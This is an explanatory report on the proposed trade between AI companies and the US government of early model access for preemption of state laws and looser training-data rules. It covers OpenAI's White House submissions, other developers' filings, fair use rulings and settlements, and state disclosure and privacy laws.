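# Trading training-data rules for government cooperation: early model access and the policy bargain in US AI regulation

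## What would AI companies and the US government be trading?

Companies that build advanced AI systems in the United States want legal freedom to keep training their models on copyrighted and public material, and they want protection from state AI laws. The federal government wants to know what the newest models can do, especially in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and its experts need to use the models to find out. In January 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed that companies work with federal testers and that the government shield those companies from certain state laws in return. OpenAI repeated the proposal in a March 2025 submission to the White House, which also argued at length for the freedom to train on copyrighted work. Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta made overlapping requests in their own submissions.

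OpenAI offered to cooperate with the government in exchange for relief from state law. It made its copyright requests separately, though in the same documents. It did not propose letting the government test its models in return for looser data rules.

### The basic concepts

The bargain concerns frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Developers train a model with software that adjusts its billions of internal numbers until it predicts a vast body of text, images and other material well. They take much of this material, called training data, from the public web, usually without asking the rights holders. Training-data rules are the copyright, privacy and transparency laws that govern what developers may use for training and what they must disclose about that data.

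The most important of these rules for the companies is fair use, the US copyright doctrine that allows some uses of protected works without the owner's permission. Courts apply it case by case, and their first rulings on AI training have reached different results, so a company that relies on fair use trains its models before it knows whether the training is legal.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. TechTarget noted during the 2025 debate that an executive order cannot preempt state AI regulations and that Congress would have to pass a law. Liability protection is a broader term for any legal rule that limits or removes a company's exposure to lawsuits or penalties, often on the condition that the company does something in return. Preemption is one way to provide it, since nobody can sue a company under a preempted state law.

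Early access means letting government evaluators use a model before its public release. The federal office that tests models is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Some reports from late 2026 call it CAISSI.

### The Economic Blueprint of January 2025

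OpenAI first set out the exchange in its Economic Blueprint, *AI in America*, published on January 13, 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office. The document is about industrial policy at least as much as safety. It compared AI with the early car industry, and said the federal government had helped that industry by sorting out a confusing mix of state roads and rules. OpenAI wanted the government to do the same for frontier models, which it defined as the most advanced large language models (systems that produce text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT) that lead on tests of capability.

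The proposed exchange takes up a few sentences in a list of ideas on security. The government would create a defined, voluntary way for developers to work with it on designing evaluations, testing models and exchanging information. Federal experts with access to classified threat intelligence would work alongside the companies' staff. "In return", the companies would receive preemption from state regulation "on the types of risks that the same national security agencies would handle".

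That last phrase narrows the offer. If federal agencies tested models for help with bioweapons, a participating company would be exempt from state rules on that risk, but it would still have to follow state laws on deepfakes or hiring software. The idea has some logic, because a company would answer to one examiner for each risk instead of dozens. OpenAI also left the states a role as places to try out AI in education and health care.

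The Blueprint covers training data in a separate section on infrastructure, alongside chips and energy. There OpenAI asked the government to ensure that AI can learn from "universal, publicly available information, just like humans do", while protecting creators from unauthorized digital replicas. It did not offer testing, or anything else, in return. It did propose a trade on a smaller item, in which agencies would digitize public records that exist only on paper, and developers who used the records would "in exchange" help the government draw insights from them for public policy.

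### The submission of March 2025

Ten days after the Blueprint, President Trump signed an executive order calling for an AI Action Plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then asked the public what the plan should include. NITRD's official record, *Comments Received in Response to* (2025), contains 10,068 responses from the comment period, which ran from February 6 to March 15.

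Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, signed and sent the company's response on March 13. Its first chapter, on preemption, opens with the exchange. Lehane (2025) proposed a framework for voluntary partnership, which he presented as continuing a tradition. The government would receive "learnings and access, where appropriate", and companies would be spared the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced so far that year. That number was rising weekly. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, cited a count of 741 from the previous week by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, and The Verge Today (2025) reported 893 within the first 80 days of the year.

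The companies would mainly give the government "access" to their models, but Lehane did not say whether evaluators would see a model before its release, for how long, or in what version. Companies large and small would work with the government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" and keep it informed about risks and new capabilities. Insurance Journal described the offer as voluntary access to models, with the AI Safety Institute as the main point of contact for companies that agreed to a review. An executive order in June 2026 first set a timetable for early access.

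The government's side of the exchange is much longer. Under Lehane's proposal, federal agencies would

- set up testing facilities on their own secure premises, including sandboxes, which are closed environments for trying out a system;
- supply companies with tools and classified threat intelligence, both against dangers that frontier models make worse (cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and against economic espionage by states such as China;
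- create "glide paths" to government contracts, national security projects among them;
- protect the confidentiality of any company information that changes hands;
- lower the barriers to companies' internal work in national security fields;
- provide participating companies with liability protection, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security.

Several of these items would serve the government as much as the companies. A developer's staff cannot check a model for classified weapons knowledge they have never seen, so useful testing partly depends on secure sites and intelligence briefings. Contracts are closer to plain payment, and Meyer saw "no small degree of chutzpah" in a company suggesting them as its own incentive.

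It is unclear how much state legislation the legal relief would cover. In the chapter's opening paragraph, Lehane suggested relief from all 781 bills, and Insurance Journal noted that the state measures then under discussion dealt with everything from deepfakes to bias. In the detailed list, he confined preemption to state rules "that focus on frontier model security" and gave one example, California's SB 1047. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Probably only a small share of the 781 bills resembled it, so most state AI legislation would survive under the narrower wording.

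Preemption is also an odd reward for individual companies, because when Congress preempts a field, states normally lose their power over everyone in it. Here only participants would benefit, so a state law could bind a company that stayed out of the partnership but not a competitor that joined. The threat of state law would push companies to join. Lehane acknowledged this in an interview carried by Insurance Journal, saying that part of the incentive "ought to be that you don't have to go through the state stuff", which he expected to be far worse than anything at the federal level.

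Preemption usually replaces state rules with federal ones, but OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership instead of federal rules. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a libertarian research center, told The Verge that the preemption proposal confused him, and The Verge Today pointed to the lack of a national framework. The White House also could not grant the relief itself. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The Commerce Department would therefore receive the access, but Congress would have to grant the relief.

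### The copyright chapter

The third chapter of the submission covers copyright. Lehane argued that OpenAI trains its models to extract patterns, linguistic structures and context from existing works, and trains them not to replicate those works for the public. On his reading, this use is transformative, meaning it gives the works a new purpose or character, and it does not erode their commercial value. He argued that fair use has therefore helped American companies attract investment and make discoveries. The rules are stricter in the European Union, which allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but lets any rights holder opt out. The British government was leaning toward a similar rule.

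Lehane then turned to national security. He argued that Chinese developers will have unfettered access to data, including copyrighted data, regardless of American law, and that if American companies lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". People disputed this at once. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, was open to some fair use arguments but thought it absurd to claim that the United States would immediately lose to China if its companies had to pay for licenses.

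The chapter ends with four requests that are mild compared with its dramatic argument. First, OpenAI wanted the government to shape international discussions on copyright and AI, and to keep other countries from imposing their legal regimes on American firms. Second, it wanted an assessment of how much data those firms have and whether foreign governments are restricting it. Third, it asked for more access to data that the government holds or pays for, which would matter most "if shifting copyright rules restrict American companies' access to training data". Fourth, it wanted officials to follow domestic debates and lawsuits and to weigh in where they saw important principles at risk.

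The four requests are for diplomacy, an inventory, public data and some help in court. None is for a new statute or an executive order. Press accounts went further than the text. Meyer described a call for a clear copyright exemption, and Insurance Journal described a call for copyright reform. The submission's introduction partly supports that reading, because Lehane complained there that the United States, among other democracies, does not clearly protect AI training by statute. Of the four requests, help in court may be worth the most, since the federal government can file briefs in cases to which it is not a party.

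Lehane offered neither model access nor testing in exchange for any of this, and he did not mention copyright in the chapter on preemption. The submission states only one exchange in which companies would receive data. It is a small one from the Blueprint that appears in the infrastructure chapter, and it would give companies digitized government records in return for policy insights. Lehane said in the interview that such government-held data could include health-care information.

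In the introduction, Lehane warned that state AI laws "may weaken the quality and level of training data" available to Americans. A state law can do this by, for example, requiring developers to disclose what they trained on. If Congress preempted state AI law using the broad wording, it would therefore loosen some training-data rules without changing federal copyright law. The narrow wording covers only frontier model security, so it probably would not loosen those rules.

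### An exchange inside a package

In an explicit exchange, each side acts only if the other does. OpenAI's proposal on state law works this way. A company that declines to take part gets no protection, and if Congress refuses the protection, companies lose much of the stated reason for taking part. The copyright requests have no such condition, so the offer of access would have stood even if the government had ignored all of them.

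The two still belong to one package. In its public summary of the submission, OpenAI (2025) listed a regulatory strategy and a copyright strategy as separate proposals that, "taken together", would strengthen America's lead in AI. It submitted both to the same office on the same day and justified both by the race with China, arguing that state laws and copyright would burden American firms but not Chinese ones. An official who accepted that reasoning about state laws in the first chapter would find it easier to accept about copyright in the third.

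This makes the package a bargain in the ordinary political sense. A company that helps the government with security testing earns goodwill, which may count when officials decide whether to support it in a copyright dispute. That is an inference about how lobbying works. OpenAI never stated it as a term, and neither side has much to hold the other to.

The administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, and Anthropic welcomed its focus on strengthening safety testing. The plan did not address whether training counts as fair use, which a Georgetown Law analysis called a surprising snub to the industry. The administration could take up testing and leave copyright alone without going back on anything OpenAI had proposed.

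### What the other companies asked for and offered

None of the other large developers offered testing in exchange for looser training-data rules, and they differed a lot in how much testing and how much loosening they proposed.

Google filed on the same day as OpenAI and made broader requests on data. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) covers three areas of law that the company says can impede access to training data. On copyright, Google defended fair use and exceptions for text and data mining, which spare developers "lengthy negotiations with data holders". On privacy, it wanted exemptions for publicly available information and a federal framework to replace the differing state laws. Its patent request concerned a Patent Office procedure for reviewing patents granted in error, and has little to do with data.

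Google also asked for preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. It argued that the matter properly belongs to the federal government, and did not present preemption as a reward for anything. It also wanted developers to be free of responsibility for misuse by customers and end users, with no condition attached. It recommended that the government maintain its own ability to evaluate frontier models in fields where it has unique expertise, and that the Commerce Department lead in creating voluntary evaluations.

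Google did propose a kind of exchange, in which a company that cooperated with Washington would gain easier entry to foreign markets. Under a norm of "home government" testing, a developer would work with its own government on narrow, rigorous assessments, and other countries would accept the results without running their own tests. Google called this "test once, run everywhere". This exchange does not involve copyright or state law.

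Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prioritized testing. In its March 6 filing, Anthropic (2025) urged the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develop national security tests with the intelligence agencies and the developers. It also asked for classified computing facilities and a team of specialists inside the government. If evidence showed that AI systems pose critical national security risks, Anthropic said, the law should require developers, including Anthropic, to test for them rather than rely on voluntary cooperation. The filing made no recommendations on fair use or preemption.

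Before OpenAI made its offer in 2025, the AI Safety Institute had already signed agreements with AI companies, including one with OpenAI in August 2024. Anthropic reported in the same filing that it had run voluntary security exercises on its models with the American and British institutes. None of this had required preemption, so companies were already providing at least part of what OpenAI proposed to trade voluntarily. Legal protection might still have persuaded more companies to take part and to keep doing so.

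Anthropic did ask for freedom to train on data, but through AI Progress, an advocacy coalition whose other members were Amazon, Cohere, Google, Meta, Midjourney, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a filing of March 14, AI Progress (2025) urged policymakers to affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use. It opposed statutory licensing, in which the law sets the terms on which anyone may use protected works, because this would require administering royalties for billions of works. It also wanted a ban on government efforts to make companies disclose or give access to source code, algorithms and datasets.

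The coalition offered no testing in return, and the ban it requested would limit access. Evaluators might be able to use a finished model, but the government could not compel a company to show them what went into it.

Microsoft asked for less on data. It wanted the government to open up its own data and other publicly funded data for training, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), which worked from a summary of the filing, also listed support for NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Neither account mentions an offer to provide models for testing, but Microsoft agreed to work with CAISI on testing in 2026. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the reason was national security expertise that only institutions like CAISI and their partner agencies have, according to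 ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

Meta made the boldest request on data and, as far as published accounts show, offered nothing on testing. PYMNTS and Platformer reported that it wanted President Trump to settle the fair use question by executive order. Most of its submission defended open models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. Newton did not find the word "safety" in the submission.

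The creative industries noticed the combination of requests. Vitale (2025) wrote to the White House as head of CreativeFuture, a coalition of more than 500 companies and organizations. She linked to Meta's filing and quoted the demand for a statement that training is "unequivocally fair use". She objected that many of the companies making such demands also disclaim any duty to stop their models from producing copies of the works they trained on. In her view, the industry wanted freedom both in what it trained on and in what its models produced, and offered creators nothing in return.

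### OpenAI's position in October 2025

In September 2025 the White House science office asked for comments again, this time on regulations that hinder AI. Lehane (2025) answered for OpenAI on October 27. Most of the letter is about electricity, and it proposes a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. Lehane also repeated the proposed exchange in a tighter form, writing that the government should work with Congress to give companies liability protection, such as preemption of state laws on frontier model security and safety, "if companies partner with the CAISI". The letter no longer mentions the 781 bills, and it now refers to Congress in the main text instead of a footnote. Lehane again left some areas to the states, naming child and teen safety, AI literacy and workforce development.

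OpenAI also made its confidentiality request more specific. In March it had asked for strong protection of company information. It now wanted sensitive technical data that companies voluntarily share with CAISI to be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records.

Lehane also requested legal relief for the testing itself. Export rules may restrict foreign nationals from testing whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons, so OpenAI asked for general authorizations to cover that work. It also asked the Justice Department to grant immunity to companies that test their safeguards against child abuse material under strict containment. These requests are much easier to justify as safety policy than preemption is, because existing law can hinder tests that the government wants.

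The letter has no copyright chapter, but this does not prove that OpenAI had given up its position, since the White House had asked a narrower question this time. Respondents on opposite sides of the fair use dispute had also come to agree that judges should settle it, according to Whitford (2025) in *White House RFI responses reveal consensus on venue for AI fair use*, although at least one organization still wanted the administration to intervene to hasten a precedent.

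## Which training-data rules are at stake?

Copyright is the most expensive training-data rule for AI companies. By late 2026, judges had ruled for developers on some kinds of copying and against them on others. State disclosure and privacy laws have cost the companies far less, but some of them, unlike copyright, could be preempted by federal law.

### Where training makes copies

The Copyright Act gives copyright owners the exclusive right to copy their works, and training involves copying at several stages. The developer downloads web pages, books and images to its servers, or buys printed books and scans them. Engineers filter the collection, strip out menus and advertisements, delete duplicates and save the cleaned versions. Software then splits the text into short pieces called tokens. During training, computers load the tokens into memory, which makes another copy.

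Copying can continue after training ends. A finished model sometimes reproduces passages it has memorized, and lawyers dispute whether its weights contain copies of the works it was trained on. Many chatbots also look up web pages and use them to write their answers. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), copies articles that may never have been in the training data.

A developer without a license needs a defense, usually fair use, for each of these copies. A court can apply fair use to each kind of copy separately, so a company can win on training and still owe a large sum for how it got the books.

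### The four fair use factors

Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to weigh together when deciding whether a use is fair. The law firm Reed Smith describes fair use as a safety valve, because copying without permission sometimes serves the public interest.

To assess the *purpose and character of the use*, judges ask whether it is transformative and whether it is commercial. Developers say training is transformative, as OpenAI told the White House. In response, rights holders cite the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, which made it harder to claim fair use when the copy serves much the same purpose as the original.

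*Nature of the work.* Copyright protects a novel more strongly than a summary of facts. This factor seldom decides a case.

Developers normally copy whole works, which usually weighs against fair use. But judges also consider whether the purpose required copying that much and how much of the work reaches the public. A developer whose model rarely reproduces the works it was trained on has a decent argument on both points.

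*Effect on the market.* Rights holders allege three harms. A chatbot's answer might replace the article it draws on. The owner might lose the fee a developer would have paid for a training license. Or the model might fill the market with cheap competing works that copy no one in particular, which is known as market dilution. Developers object that the lost-fee argument is circular, since they would owe a fee only if training were not fair use. They object to the dilution theory because copyright does not normally protect authors from competition. The rulings so far differ most on this factor.

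### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The only appeals court decision on AI training to date concerns Ross Intelligence, a small company that no longer operates. Ross built a search engine for lawyers that competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. According to the ABA Journal, Westlaw refused to license the headnotes to Ross because Ross was a competitor.

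Ross got them indirectly. It hired a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, to write about 25,000 training memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labeled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The memo writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and most of the passages labeled "great" were ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. The software learned from these examples which passages answer which questions. Lawyers who used the product saw only text from the opinions, which nobody owns.

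Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defense in Delaware in February 2025. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit called this an abrupt shift from his earlier view that the training might qualify as fair use. He found infringement of 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes in dispute and left the rest for trial. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), another law firm, the nature of the work and the amount copied favored Ross, but purpose and market effect favored Thomson Reuters and outweighed those factors. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used that data to train its own tools.

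On appeal, Ross told the Third Circuit in March 2026 that fair use in AI training is "paramount" to national security, as Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) recounts. OpenAI had made the same argument to the White House. Ross also relied on *ASTM v. UpCodes*, which the same court decided in April 2026. The judges found that a website was probably making fair use of privately written building standards when it republished them word for word, because local governments had adopted them as law. The law firm Sterne Kessler warned that this precedent could also hurt Ross. UpCodes had won partly because the standards body failed to prove lost sales, and Thomson Reuters had better evidence. At the hearing, Ross conceded that its product and Westlaw were "at some level" the same to a user.

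The Third Circuit ruled against Ross on September 29, 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose while hoping to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had compared its prices with Westlaw's in its advertising, and some law firms had switched to Ross.

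People disagree about how much the ruling should worry OpenAI or Google. Madigan (2026) states the rights holders' view in the title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court's handling of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express the idea. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the panel expressly noted that Ross's system was not generative, though lawyers expect the panel's reasoning to be tested in the generative AI cases almost immediately.

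Ross competed with the source of its data more directly than the companies in the Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI suits do, as Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* before the hearing. That difference favors the larger companies, since a general chatbot does many things that a novel does not. But Ross lost even though its product never showed users a headnote, so keeping copied text out of a product's answers is not a complete defense. The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Judges in New York and California, where most of the big cases are, can choose whether to follow it.

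### Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other that training generative models on books was fair use, though their reasons partly conflict.

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Judge William Alsup found that training Claude on their books was highly transformative, and compared the model to a reader who learns to write by reading. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books. Alsup also rejected their market dilution argument, reasoning that they might as well complain about schools that teach children to write well.

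Judge Vince Chhabria thought the comparison to teaching schoolchildren was a poor one, because a model can produce competing books much faster and in much greater volume. He suggested that training without permission would therefore be illegal in many circumstances. Meta still won this case. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Chhabria found the company's use of the books to train its Llama models highly transformative, so the thirteen authors suing Meta had to win decisively on market effect, and they had produced no evidence of harm. They had barely argued that books generated by the model would dilute the market for their own, which was the theory he found most promising.

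| Factor | Ross (trial court) | Bartz (training copies) | Kadrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Against fair use | For | For |
| Nature of work | For | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | For |
| Market effect | Against | For | For, because the authors offered no evidence |
| Outcome | Not fair use | Fair use | Fair use |

In all three cases the outcome depended on the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. Kadrey is the weaker victory for the industry, because other authors could bring the same claim with an economist's report on falling sales and perhaps win. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* likewise concludes that, after the two California decisions, whether training is fair use still depends on the facts of later cases.

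### Lawful copies and pirated ones

Alsup ruled only partly for Anthropic, because he treated acquiring the books as a separate act from training on them. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, scanned them and discarded the originals. Alsup considered this fair use because it only changed the format of copies the company owned. Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent central library, including books it might never use for training. He found that this was not fair use, and that buying a copy later would not excuse an earlier download.

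Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, but Chhabria took a different approach and judged the downloading in light of its ultimate purpose, which was training. A separate claim remained open, that Meta had distributed books to others through the file-sharing software it used to get them.

Courts have not settled whether a fair purpose can excuse obtaining works from a pirated source. This matters for any promise the government might make about fair use. A statute declaring that training is fair use would help a company that bought or licensed its library, but it might not help one that took its library from a pirate site unless Congress also addressed how the works were acquired.

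The press cases raise a similar problem with paywalls. *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, September 2026) reported that newly unsealed material in the OpenAI litigation could prompt more lawsuits and strengthen publishers in licensing talks. OpenAI's policy documents rely on a comparison with human readers, but a developer that gets around a paywall has a much weaker claim to be reading what anyone may read.

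### New York Times v. OpenAI

The largest undecided case is in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel sent a dozen similar suits to one judge, Sidney Stein. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling made without a trial when the facts on a point aren't seriously disputed. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6. He had not ruled by mid-November.

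PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarizes the news publishers' October brief. The publishers argue that a chatbot delivers news to readers just as a newspaper does, so the copying serves the same purpose as the original. They say the defendants' experts admitted that the models did not need news articles to generalize, which would leave the copying without a justification under *Warhol*. They also deny that putting articles online gave permission to copy them, citing their terms of use and their efforts to block crawlers.

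OpenAI and Microsoft answer that the models learn from the articles and do not reproduce them. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called training "among the most clearly transformative uses" that a court has had to evaluate (brief quoted in Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The Justice Department also backs the fair use defense (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*).

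The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took neither side. It told the court that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Stein could rule the same way. Developers could then train without licenses but would need them for live search results. Those licenses would cost much less than licensing the whole training set, though search is a growing part of what chatbots do. A judge also has better grounds for finding market harm in the news cases than with the novels in Kadrey, because a reader who gets the answer from a chatbot may well skip the article.

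### The Copyright Office's report

The US Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, published its view in a "pre-publication" report in May 2025, a few weeks before the California rulings. The Office advises Congress, and courts may consult its views but do not have to follow them.

The Copyright Office concluded that some training is fair use and some is not. Noncommercial research that does not make the works available to the public is most likely to qualify. A company is least likely to qualify if it copies expressive works from pirate sources to generate competing content when it could reasonably have bought a license. The Office counted knowing use of pirated material against a developer, though not decisively, and counted safeguards that stop a model from reproducing its sources in the developer's favor. It was more doubtful about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), particularly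 where the output summarizes an article that the user would otherwise have read.

The Office accepted dilution as a possible harm under the market factor. Chhabria later accepted it too, but Alsup did not. The Office recommended letting the licensing market develop and considering targeted measures only where licensing fails, and it did not ask Congress for a new statute. The report is of limited use to a company deciding what to train on, because the Office gave no firm answer for the middle cases, which include large commercial models trained on mixed sources.

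### What a loss can cost

A copyright owner who wins can ask for statutory damages without proving any financial loss. Congress set the range, which is normally $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Judges and juries have wide discretion within it. The total depends on the number of works infringed, not on how many times the developer copied each one.

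After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated library, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the Bartz case. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. AP (2026) reported that the deal covers more than 482,000 books, at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91 percent of them. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported that the settlement is the largest known in an American copyright case and that the judge rejected objections that it was too small.

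The book count is far below seven million because many files were duplicates or fell outside the terms of the class. Among other conditions, a book had to have been registered on time with the Copyright Office, which the law generally requires for statutory damages. The possible bills for 482,000 books are as follows.

| Basis | Per work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum | $750 | $361.5 million |
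| Settlement | about $3,110 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.46 billion |
| Maximum for willful infringement | $150,000 | $72.3 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the minimum and about 2 percent of the maximum. A jury would have been unlikely to award $150,000 for every book, and a judge might have cut such an award as excessive, but the company could not rule it out. A 2 percent chance of paying the maximum has an expected cost of about $1.45 billion, close to what Anthropic paid. The maximum would have equaled about 40 percent of the company's value, which investors had put at $183 billion that same month.

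The highest total is 200 times the lowest, for the same books and the same conduct. A company can budget for a known license fee or fine, but it is much harder to plan for a bill that might be a third of a billion dollars or might be ruinous. That uncertainty gives plaintiffs leverage to obtain settlements even when their case is weak. A clear rule would therefore have some value to developers even if it cost them money. But the companies are asking for more than clarity. In 2025, AI Progress, the industry coalition, opposed a compulsory license at a fixed price, which would also have been clear.

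The settlement also shows the limits of the rule they want. Alsup had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, but Anthropic still paid $1.5 billion because the remaining claim concerned the pirated copies. A law that protected only training would not have covered that claim. The settlement released claims over past conduct but gave Anthropic no license for future use, and authors can still sue over what Claude produces.

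The potential damages in New York are larger. By Rijo's count, the publishers assert 10.8 million works. At the minimum of $750 each, damages would be $8.1 billion. At $150,000 each, they would be $1.62 trillion, more than any court would order or any company could pay. The total depends heavily on what counts as a work. The publishers say damages apply to each article, but the Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. If Stein counted each newspaper edition as one work, and each edition held 100 of the articles, the minimum would drop from $8.1 billion to $81 million.

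Plaintiffs are still filing new claims. In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, Harfield (2026) counted eight new AI copyright suits that month. A California judge had earlier told a group of writers, including the journalist John Carreyrou, to sue Anthropic, Apple, Google, Perplexity, Nvidia and xAI separately, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*. The companies wanted separate suits, which make suing them more expensive and put the claims before more judges, who may disagree.

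### State disclosure laws

States cannot write their own copyright law, but they can make developers reveal what they trained on. California's AB 2013, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that Californians can use, whether free or paid, if the developer released or substantially modified them since the start of 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website. Among other things, the summary must cover

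- the sources or owners of the datasets, and roughly how many data points they contain;
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they include personal information;
- when the developer collected the data and first used it;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that software generated.

The law exempts systems built solely for security or for operating aircraft, and systems for national security or defense that only federal agencies can use. It sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably rely on California's general law on unfair business practices.

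Posting a summary costs companies little, but they fear how others will use it. An author who suspects that a model was trained on her books has to show that the developer copied them, and her lawyer can use a public list of sources to work out where to look for evidence. Competitors can learn from the list too. In 2025, AI Progress asked the White House to stop governments from forcing companies to disclose their datasets. AB 2013 requires a mild form of that disclosure.

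xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general in December 2025 to stop the law. It argued that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, which the state would be taking without compensation, that the law forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and that the required level of detail is too vague. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law while the case continued. He found xAI's description of its secrets too general to show that it was likely to win. The vagueness complaint has some force, since nobody can tell from the phrase "high-level summary" whether a developer must name individual datasets. But a developer can use the same vagueness to say very little, which makes it harder to argue that the law destroys a trade secret.

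Connecticut took a narrower approach. Since July 2026 it has required businesses covered by its privacy law to tell people whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models.

### Privacy and scraping

Developers collect most web data by scraping, or using software to download pages in bulk. Scraped pages often contain personal information, including names, faces and personal histories. American privacy law is fairly lenient about collecting it. California's main privacy statute does not cover information that people have lawfully made public, and most other state privacy laws have a similar exception. The exemption Google requested in 2025 would have extended nationwide what many states already allow.

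Biometric law is stricter. Illinois requires consent before a company collects a person's faceprint and lets individuals sue over violations. Clearview AI scraped billions of photographs to build a face recognition tool. In 2025 it settled claims under the Illinois law and others by giving the people affected 23 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $52 million. Texas, by contrast, has exempted much AI training from its biometric law since January 2026, unless the system's purpose is to identify individuals.

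Website owners can also object to scraping, with mixed success. In 2022 a federal appeals court in California found that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not break the federal anti-hacking law. The scraper, hiQ Labs, later lost because it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Contract claims can also fail. In 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed a suit by X, the social network, against the scraping company Bright Data, partly because X was using state law to control posts that belonged to its users, which conflicted with the federal Copyright Act.

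Federal regulators enforcing privacy rules can make a company delete its models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the face recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. A developer that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would probably fear such an order more than a fine.

### What preemption could remove

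Congress could displace AB 2013 with a law that preempted state rules on AI development in general. Such a law would probably also displace Connecticut's notice requirement on language models, although a court might treat that requirement as ordinary privacy law. OpenAI's narrower wording would probably leave both in place, since neither deals with frontier model security.

General privacy and biometric laws are harder to override. Illinois wrote its biometric statute in 2008 for fingerprint scanners and similar devices, and it applies to any company that collects faceprints, so a clause aimed at laws that regulate AI might well not cover it. To be sure of overriding such laws, Congress would have to say so explicitly, most likely in the kind of federal privacy statute that Google requested. The same is true of contract law, which lets a website enforce its terms against a scraper whether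 or not the scraper is training a model.

Federal preemption overrides only state law, so it would leave in place the FTC's powers, the federal rules on children's data, and all of copyright law. If Congress had preempted every state AI law in 2025, Anthropic would still have owed the authors $1.5 billion, and Judge Stein would still have the same case before him.

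## Who in government can loosen training-data rules?

No single federal office controls the training-data rules. Federal judges decide whether a use of copyrighted work is fair. Congress can amend the Copyright Act, and only Congress can expressly preempt state law. CAISI, the part of the Commerce Department that would receive early access to the models, can do none of these things. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 footnote that preemption requires an act of Congress.

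No Commerce Department official can commit Congress or the courts, so a company could cooperate fully and get nothing in return if a bill stalled in committee. The executive branch still has some influence because training data falls under several kinds of law.

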